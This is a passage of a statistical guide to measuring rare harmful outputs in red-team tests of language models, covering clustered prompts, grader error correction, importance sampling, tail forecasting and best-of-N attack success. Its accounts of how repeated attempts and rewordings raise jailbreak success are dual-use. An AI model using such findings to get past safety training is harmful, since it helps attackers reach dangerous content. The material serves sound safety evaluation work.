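Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, and a grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures in a rare category. If the red team writes D's 2,995 queries in groups of ten similar prompts, they are equivalent to about 1,576 independent queries after the usual correction. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless responses, it will produce about 15 false failures in D, compared with an expected 0.3 real ones.

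### Prompts built from one template

Red teams often write prompts by filling a limited number of templates, such as a role-play scenario, with different details. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others, so the second result adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the correlation between the results of two queries from the same template, and it is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. To find its effect on precision, add up the scores of m queries from one template. The variance of the sum contains m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), so it equals

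m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of queries by it gives the effective sample size. With ten queries per template and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,995 queries give an effective sample size of 1,576, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.10 to 0.19 percent. Kaur also gives an example with 25 queries per template, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size falls to 881. Any unequal weights would reduce it further.

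Clustering also makes the overall rate less precise. If every stratum had a design effect of 1.9, the floor design's standard error would rise from 0.160 to 0.22 percentage points. The best split of queries across strata would stay the same, because every stratum's variance would grow by the same factor. If only C's prompts came from large templates, with a design effect of 3.4, Neyman allocation would multiply C's standard deviation by √3.4 and give C about 1,380 queries instead of 800.

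The design effect is a rough correction for a clean run because it describes variance. Several failures in one template add a lot to the variance, but a single failure is enough to spoil a clean run. A beta-binomial model calculates the chance of a clean run directly. It gives each template its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats the queries within a template as independent at that rate. To produce an average rate p and a correlation ρ, the distribution's two parameters must be, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows,

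α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that all m queries from one template are clean is then

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

and raising this to the power of the number of templates gives the chance that the whole run is clean. The table applies both methods to 2,995 clean queries with ten per template.

| ρ | Chance of a clean run at 1 in 1,000 (beta-binomial) | Upper bound: design effect | Upper bound: beta-binomial |
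|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| 1 | 74% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At a ρ of 0.1, the team would need 4,290 queries from 429 templates to return the bound to 1 in 1,000. Calculating from the design effect would give about 5,690 queries. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound on the actual counts and a bound from a model of the clustering. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

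A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because all-zero results fit any correlation. The team has to use an estimate from categories where the model does fail, or assume the worst and count each template as a single query. In the worst case, 2,995 queries from 300 templates count as only 300, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. Writing more templates, with fewer queries from each, makes the bound depend less on the assumed ρ.

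Clustering matters little when prompts are rarely repeated. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) checked this on Chatbot Arena, a site where users write their own prompts and compare two models' answers. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the variance practically unchanged for every pair of models.

At the other extreme, Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial. A second independent trial would require a different operator to start again without any information from the first.

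### Counting prompts and counting responses

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a team may sample several responses to each prompt. The harm rate per prompt then differs from the harm rate per response.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Of 328 held-out prompts, four led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2 percent, with a two-sided 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent if the prompts are treated as independent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, that number could be from 4 to 20, and the rate per response from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

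Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the second rate. The card does say that about half the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected. Publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt would have resolved the question without further testing. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

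### How many responses to sample per prompt

Suppose the team uses J prompts and samples k responses to each. Let σ²_between be the variance of the harm rate from prompt to prompt, and σ²_within the average variance among responses to the same prompt. The estimated harm rate has variance

σ²_between / J + σ²_within / (J k)

and the test costs J(c_prompt + k c_response), where c_prompt is the cost of writing a prompt and c_response the cost of sampling and grading a response. Multiplying the variance by the cost removes J and leaves

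σ²_between c_prompt + σ²_within c_response + k σ²_between c_response + σ²_within c_prompt / k

Only the last two terms depend on k. Setting their derivative to zero gives

k = √(c_prompt σ²_within / (c_response σ²_between))

Collecting more responses per prompt is worthwhile when prompts are expensive or when the model's responses to the same prompt vary a lot. The ratio σ²_within/σ²_between equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If an expert's prompt costs 20 times as much as a response, the best k is about 4 or 5 when ρ is 0.5, and 2 or 3 when ρ is 0.75.

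If prompts cost nothing, the formula gives zero, so the team should sample the minimum of one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a fixed number of responses. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which tests candidate versions of a model during fine-tuning, follows the same rule and notes that k responses to one prompt give as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones.

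That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k becomes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models five times on each of 99 coding problems and found a median correlation between runs of 0.74 or 0.77, depending on the prompt wording. At those values, even unlimited reruns of one problem provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent problems. The half-affected prompt in the Claude 2 card suggests that refusals may be less consistent than coding results, so a red team should measure ρ on its own prompts.

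The same formula gives the best number of queries per template. If a new template costs 20 times as much as a query and ρ is 0.1, that number is about 13. Using one query per template would cost nearly four times as much for the same precision. For the upper bound after a run with no failures, the best number under the beta-binomial model is higher, about 24, because repeated failures within a template no longer matter.

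The red team's budget of 10,000 counts only queries. If it can generate varied prompts cheaply, it should use each prompt once.

### False alarms and missed failures

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. In medical testing, d is the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. The share of all responses flagged is

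r = p d + (1 − p) f

Suppose the grader detects 90 percent of harmful responses and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

| Stratum | True harm rate | Share flagged | False alarms among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday abusive content | 2% | 2.29% | 21% |
| B: fraud and cyber misuse | 1% | 1.40% | 35% |
| C: self-harm | 5% | 4.98% | 10% |
| D: mass-casualty weapons | 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% |
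| All | 1.895% | 2.20% | 22% |

In C, the grader's two kinds of mistake almost cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whenever a grader makes both kinds, there is a harm rate at which they cancel exactly. Here that rate is 4.8 percent. Below it, the grader overstates the harm rate, and the relative error grows as failures become rarer.

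With 15 flags in 2,995 queries, the upper bound on D's rate is about 0.77 percent, nearly eight times the target. Even a model that never fails would almost certainly be flagged at least once. More queries wouldn't bring the bound down to the target, because the measured rate would settle at 0.5 percent.

The remedy for false alarms in D is cheap. Experts can check the 15 flagged responses by hand. If they find that all 15 are harmless, the team has a clean run again, but only for failures that the grader can detect. The chance that a query produces a confirmed failure is p × d, so a clean run of n queries gives the bound

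p ≤ about 3 / (n d)

At a detection rate of 80 percent, D's bound rises from 0.10 to 0.125 percent, and the team needs 3,744 queries to bring it back to 0.10 percent.

### Grader disagreement

Asking an automated grader to judge the same response again does little to reduce its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each response ten times. A model's ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

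Using different graders helps more than calling the same grader repeatedly. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models rate the safety of 141 responses to AILuminate's demonstration prompts. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average safety rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Variation between repeated calls to the same grader accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

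Using three graders and three wordings of the grading instructions would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single grader and wording. Messing also estimates that the usual standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications, including this safety test. These figures measure agreement, and three graders can agree on a wrong answer. Human labels are needed to find out how often the graders are right.

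### Correcting for known error rates

If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the formula for r to recover the harm rate:

p̂ = (r − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. In the example, it converts the flagged share of 2.196 percent to the true share of 1.895 percent.

In practice, the team has to estimate f and d from responses that people have labelled. With m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses in this calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

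[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

The last two terms in the brackets have the same form as the variance in a test with two strata, so the best split of the labels is a Neyman allocation, with m₀ proportional to (1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) and m₁ to p√(d(1 − d)). In the example, 924 of the 1,000 calibration labels should go to harmless responses and 76 to harmful ones. Even with this split, uncertainty about the grader contributes 0.26 percentage points to the standard error of the overall rate, compared with 0.19 from sampling error in the 10,000 queries under the floor design.

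The correction fails in D. The grader flags 0.509 percent of D's responses, and the team has to subtract a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent to find a true rate of 0.01 percent. If the team estimated the false-alarm rate from 1,000 harmless responses, that estimate alone would have a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, 22 times D's true rate. Even if the team knew both of the grader's error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would make the corrected rate negative about 44 percent of the time. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to the size of D's true rate would take about 630,000 queries.

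Epidemiologists had this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, reanalysed an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 volunteers, or 1.5 percent, tested positive. In the initial validation data, the test had wrongly flagged three of 371 known negative samples as positive. At that rate, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false. The corrected prevalence estimate is about 0.85 percent, but the exact confidence interval included zero, so those data could not rule out that every positive was false. Cai and colleagues also give a version for weighted strata, but its approximation needs roughly ten or more positive results in each stratum, which D would have only because of its false alarms.

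The correction can also be wrong if it uses error rates measured in other categories. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 0.6 percent on weapons responses but the team used the 0.5 percent it had measured elsewhere, D's corrected rate would be 0.12 percent, 12 times too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in comparisons between models. The divisor d − f measures how well a grader separates the two kinds of response, and when it is zero, the grader's verdicts carry no information. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, d − f for the grader Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models would bias the comparison, and the small divisor would magnify that bias. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, this bias made the better model look clearly worse.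 A red team that compares two versions of a model should therefore label responses from both.

### Correcting a cheap grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's average without estimating its two error rates separately. The cheap grader scores every response, and people label a random sample of them. The team then adds the average difference between the human and automated scores to the grader's overall rate:

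p̂ = (grader's average on the unlabelled responses) + (average of human score − grader's score on the labelled ones)

The estimate is correct on average however poor the grader is, provided the human labels are right and the labelled responses are a random sample of the same population. Its variance is approximately

r(1 − r)/n + Var(human score − grader's score)/m

with n unlabelled and m labelled responses. A good grader makes the differences small, so a few labels are enough to estimate their average.

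Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's scores by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance, so a poor grader has less influence. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

The table shows the results of applying these methods to 10,000 random queries from the whole example population, with 1,000 human labels. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen human labels that would give the same precision without a grader.

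| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0.15, plus a bias of 0.30 | |
| Human labels alone | 0.43 | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.33 | 1,660 |
| PPI | 0.30 | 2,030 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.70) | 0.26 | 2,660 |
| Humans label every flagged response and 780 others | 0.20 | 4,600 |

The last method treats flagged and unflagged responses as two strata. People check all of the roughly 220 flags, which removes the false alarms, and use the remaining labels to look for missed failures. This does better than PPI++ because it uses more labels on flagged responses, where the grader is most often wrong. But the 780 unflagged responses should contain only one or two missed failures, and there is a 22 percent chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the estimate would be about 0.19 points too low and its standard error would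 be misleadingly small.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled responses come from a different population. It remains valid if the share of harmful responses changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same, whereas PPI can become biased. Fiedler's results show that those rates can differ between models. A red team can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of its own test responses and using PPI.

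### Allocating the human labels across categories

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI within each stratum, with a separate λ_h, and combine the results using the target weights. The best number of human labels in stratum h is

m_h in proportion to W_h × (standard deviation of human score − λ_h × grader's score)

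This is Neyman allocation with the grader's errors in place of the harm scores. The number of labels a category needs therefore depends on how erratic the grader is there, rather than on how often the model fails. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for studies in which people score only some of the essays. It adds that stratifying helps most when the grader's average error differs between strata, for example because the grader is too harsh in one and too lenient in another.

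In the red team's example, with λ_h at 1 and the same grader error rates everywhere, 1,000 labels would divide into 706 for A, 234 for B, 59 for C and 1 for D, which is close to proportional allocation. If the grader were less accurate on self-harm, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 70 percent, C's share would rise to about 136.

Fisch and colleagues tested stratified PPI on Seahorse, a collection of human-rated summaries, to estimate how often a model's summaries were faithful to their source. They divided the summaries into ten strata by the automated grader's score and used the grader's stated confidence to guess the standard deviations. With 300 human ratings, the confidence interval was about as narrow as one from 600 ratings without the grader. In a question-answering test, stratified PPI narrowed the interval by up to about 30 percent compared with human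 labels alone, while ordinary PPI++ narrowed it by 20 percent.

Much of this benefit comes from stratifying by the grader's score. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the two steps separately on eight combinations of automated judge and human preference data. Without score strata, a fitted linear correction reduced the mean squared error by 5 to 38 percent. With ten score strata, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced it by only another 1.0 to 3.5 percent, because the strata had already used most of the information in the scores.

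They also tried learning the allocation from a pilot set of human labels. Averaging the learned allocation with one based on the judge's scores reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, by a median of 7 percent. But the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time, because the pilot results influenced how many labels each stratum received.

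More accurate estimates for each system did not always lead to better choices between systems. With 100 labels per system, the allocation based on the judge's scores picked the wrong system as best 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional allocation. At 250 labels, it still chose wrongly more often, even though its estimates were more accurate for most systems.

### Human labels in the weapons category

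D needs its own plan for human labels as well as its own minimum number of queries. With 1,000 labels in D, plain PPI would have a standard error of at least 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for the human labels alone. The grader makes the estimate worse because its false alarms vary far more than the real failures do. PPI++ would set λ close to zero, giving the grader almost no weight.

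Checking a random sample of unflagged responses doesn't help much. If experts check 1,000 of them and find no missed failures, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures is 0.3 percent, three times the target for D. To reach 0.1 percent, they would have to read nearly all 2,995 responses. That may still be the best choice if the experts have time.

Alternatively, the team can measure the grader's detection rate on responses already known to be harmful. If the grader flags all 59 such responses, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 95 percent of similar ones. The bound on D then depends on two estimates, so the team has to split the 5 percent chance of error between them. If it allots 1 percent to the detection rate estimate and 4 percent to the harm rate estimate, it would need 90 harmful responses, all detected, and 3,387 weapons queries with no confirmed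 failures.

The 90 responses have to come from somewhere else, such as a model without safety training, because the model under test almost never produces one. These responses may be easier to recognize than the tested model's real failures. A model that usually refuses might fail by giving partial or technical help that doesn't look dangerous, and a grader that flags every blatant example could miss most of those failures.

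## What can be done when failures are too rare to sample?

Even if the team in the example used all 10,000 queries on D, it would expect to see only one failure. A red team can instead draw responses from a source that fails more often and correct for the difference, or it can measure more common failures and extrapolate to the rare ones. Both approaches can estimate harm rates far below the limit of plain sampling, but they depend on assumptions that the team often can't check from its test results.

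### Rare prompts and rare responses

D's harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could arise in two ways. The model might always answer one out of 10,000 different weapons requests and always refuse the rest, or it might answer each request about once in 10,000 attempts.

If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, repeating a prompt reveals nothing new, so the team has to search for the prompts that fail. If every prompt instead has the same small chance of failing, the team can estimate that chance by sampling one prompt many times. An attacker can also repeat a prompt, and at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

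Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found many failures of the second kind. They sent five safety-trained open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. The table compares each model's most likely response with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
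|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader judged these responses, and with so many per request, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag at least one response to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its responses.

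The failure rate also depends on how a request is worded, so an accurate rate for one prompt is weak evidence about its category. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent under the riskiest rewording. In a check on 100 requests, with 100 responses to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of their riskiest rewordings.

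### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deals with rare responses to a given prompt. The team sends the prompt to an altered version of the model that fails more often, and gives each harmful response a weight that corrects for this. If the original model produces response x with probability P(x) and the altered model produces it with probability Q(x), the estimate from n responses is

p̂ = (1/n) × sum of y_i × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

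where y_i is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get P(x) and Q(x).

The estimate is correct on average because the altered model produces x with probability Q(x), and multiplying this by P(x)/Q(x) gives P(x). This holds only if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

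Suppose the original model fails on one weapons prompt once in 10,000 attempts. It sometimes gives a full answer but more often gives partial technical help. The table shows two altered models that could serve as the source. For simplicity, all responses of the same kind have the same weight.

| Kind of response | Original model | Source 1 | Weight | Source 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
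| Partial technical help | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 8 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.79999 | 1.25 |

The team expects 200 harmful responses among 1,000 from source 1. The estimate is then 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is 6 percent of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 million responses to match this precision.

Source 2 fails just as often, but almost always with a full answer. The team again expects 200 harmful responses, but there is a 99 percent chance that none of the 1,000 responses gives partial technical help. In that case the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, and the calculated standard error is still only about 6 percent of the estimate, so nothing in the results looks wrong. If one response does give partial help, its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, which is 80 times too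 high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a single test will almost certainly give a figure that is too low.

Drawing a tenth of the responses from the original model would limit every weight to 10 and so prevent the largest overestimates. It wouldn't solve the main problem, because a sample of 1,000 would still have a 98 percent chance of containing no response that gives partial help.

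Grading errors also affect the estimate. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless responses, source 1 should produce about four false alarms, each with a weight of 1.25. Together they add 0.005 to the estimate, 50 times the true rate. The weights show which flags affect the estimate most, so experts could remove nearly all of this error by checking those four responses.

### How well importance sampling has worked

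Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the harm rate for each StrongREJECT request. Most of their estimates from 1,000 responses by an altered model agreed with estimates from 10,000 responses by the original. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. When they measured flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behavior.

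The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. It excluded requests for which the original model gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the reference figure is based on about one failure. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers of a commercial model rarely have.

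Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, solved the reference problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. In most of their 319 events, a particular word appears in a short text written by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, two small language models. The model assigns a probability to that word coming next at every position. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, then averaging the totals over ordinary samples, gives an accurate reference even if the word never appears in those samples.

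The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column includes the resources used to prepare the altered model.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | True probability | Plain samples | Importance samples | Total computing cost compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a 50-token text (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | about 950 times lower |
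| Three words in a set order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| Three words in a set order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times higher |
| Three words in any order | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | 146 times higher |

Preparing the altered model is wasteful for common failures. At about D's harm rate, importance sampling used more computing than plain sampling but less than 1 percent as many samples. A red team that pays experts to grade responses would care more about the number of samples. But the accuracy standard is loose, because an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would count as close enough for D.

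Importance sampling saved less when an event could happen in more ways. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples for three words in a set order, but at most 196 times fewer for three words in any order, because the altered model had to produce all the possible orders. Harmful answers can take far more forms than this. Yang and colleagues also warn that the effective sample size calculated from the observed weights can look adequate even when most of the probability lies in failures that never appeared; this happens with source 2.

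*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by shifting effort toward riskier responses while the original model is still writing. Suppose the model starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. Partway through, 95 look like ordinary refusals and five look more likely to end in harm. The method drops some of the ordinary responses and copies the riskier ones, so that 50 continue in each group. It then divides each group's total weight equally, giving each ordinary response a weight of 0.019 and each riskier one 0.001. After several rounds of this, the estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the harmful responses.

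This estimate is correct on average however the team groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it less precise. At each stage, the variance has the same form as in a stratified sample, so Neyman's rule also applies. The experiments, however, gave each group about the same number of responses.

### Searching for rare prompts

When the failures come from a few unusual prompts, the team has to sample prompts instead of responses. Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by estimating the probability that a random input would lead a very small model to produce one particular output. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced them and returned zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal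 activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate because it treated those parts as independent. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates, and for weapons risks an overestimate is usually safer than an underestimate.

Another approach breaks one small probability into several larger ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth level is

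0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

At each level, the method keeps the most severe tenth of the prompts and generates variations on them that also reach that level. With 1,000 prompts per level, the standard error after 4,000 queries would be about 19 percent of the rate if the variations were independent. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 queries for the same precision. Variations on the same prompt tend to produce similar results, so the actual reduction in queries is smaller.

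Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only their responses. They measured extremely long responses and, for the ten open models, endless repetition, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The method relies on intermediate levels, which response length provides because it varies by degree. To use it with a grader that records only "refused" or "answered", a red team would need to replace those labels with a graded measure of how close a response came to helping.

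The vocabulary of a separate language model determined which random prompts were likely, and changing that model changed the rates. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A team can also extrapolate from a small set of prompts to the much larger number it expects after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They start with the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful output. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

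−ln Q(n) = c / n^k

and estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest fails once in 100,000 attempts and the tenth riskiest once in a million. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 11.5, which is 0.83 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in n has the same effect, −ln Q(n) falls to 8.0 at n = 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about once in 3,000 attempts.

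The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the other errors must have been very large. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

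Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled responses and checked them for key terms, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the later ones. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would break this assumption. The forecast also assumes that the curve continues beyond the data, and the experiments checked this only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set.

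Angell and colleagues use a simpler forecast that doesn't assume a curve. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. It worked well when they used 30 percent of the reworded prompts to predict the other 70 percent. But it always puts the chance of a prompt worse than the worst one in the test at zero, and that chance is the main thing a team would want to know about D.

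Forecasts can also help a team decide how to spend its search budget. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between two models for writing attack prompts, one 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other. The forecast was right about which model was the better use of the money in 63 percent of 223 cases, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time.

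### Predicting the effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests would succeed at least once in N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own success probability per attempt and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

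S(N) = 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If the team has already measured the share S(n) with n attempts per request, it only needs to estimate α:

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80 percent should succeed within 1,000. The study's baseline uses each request's observed success rate. That rate is zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts, so here the baseline would predict almost no increase.

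SABER used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict what share of them would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction still gives an older figure of 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the paper's 12 results. The errors in those results range from zero to 6.05 points.

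The beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds. If that share were 20 percent and α stayed at 0.3, the prediction in the example would fall from 80 to 70 percent. A short test can't easily distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

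The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded on fewer requests than another when each request got one attempt, but on more when each got 15. SABER can't be used on D after a test with no successes, because estimating α requires some.

### Sampling real traffic by risk score

After release, a company can measure harm in actual use. Social media platforms do something similar when they estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking their rules. A classifier's scores can set each post's chance of human review, and inverse-probability weights then correct for the uneven sampling. This is better than counting the posts the classifier flags, because that count changes whenever the classifier does. Poor scores make the weighted estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided every post has some chance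 of selection.

When violations are rare, the best probability of selecting item i under Neyman's rule is roughly proportional to √r_i, where r_i is the estimated probability that the item is a violation. To estimate the share of views that go to violations, the company also multiplies √r_i by the item's number of views.

Suppose a company has logs of 100,000 weapons requests, ten of which received harmful answers, and can review 3,000 of them. A random sample would contain 0.3 harmful answers on average. If a classifier gives high scores to 1,000 of the requests, including eight of the ten failures, the company can review all 1,000 and a random 2,000 of the others. It will find those eight failures, and its estimate of the failure rate will have about 30 percent of the variance it would have with the random sample.

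However, score-guided sampling gives a worse upper bound. If the 2,000 low-scoring requests contain no failures, the bound for all weapons requests is about 0.16 percent, compared with 0.10 percent for a random sample of 3,000 with no failures. This method uses a third of the reviews on 1 percent of the requests, which leaves fewer for ruling out failures that the classifier misses. It is therefore better for estimating a failure rate than for showing that the rate is low.

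### How these methods change the allocation

If a method reduces the variance in stratum h by a factor of v_h, each query there does the work of v_h plain queries. The variance of D's estimated rate becomes p_D(1 − p_D)/(v_D n_D), and the best allocation with severity weights is

n_h in proportion to W_h s_h σ_h / √v_h

The table applies this to the example with a severity weight of 10,000 for D.

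| Variance reduction in D | Queries to D | Equivalent plain queries | Standard error of D's rate, as a share of the rate | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,282 | 4,282 | 153% | 0.177 |
| 10-fold | 1,914 | 19,140 | 72% | 0.149 |
| 100-fold | 697 | 69,700 | 38% | 0.138 |

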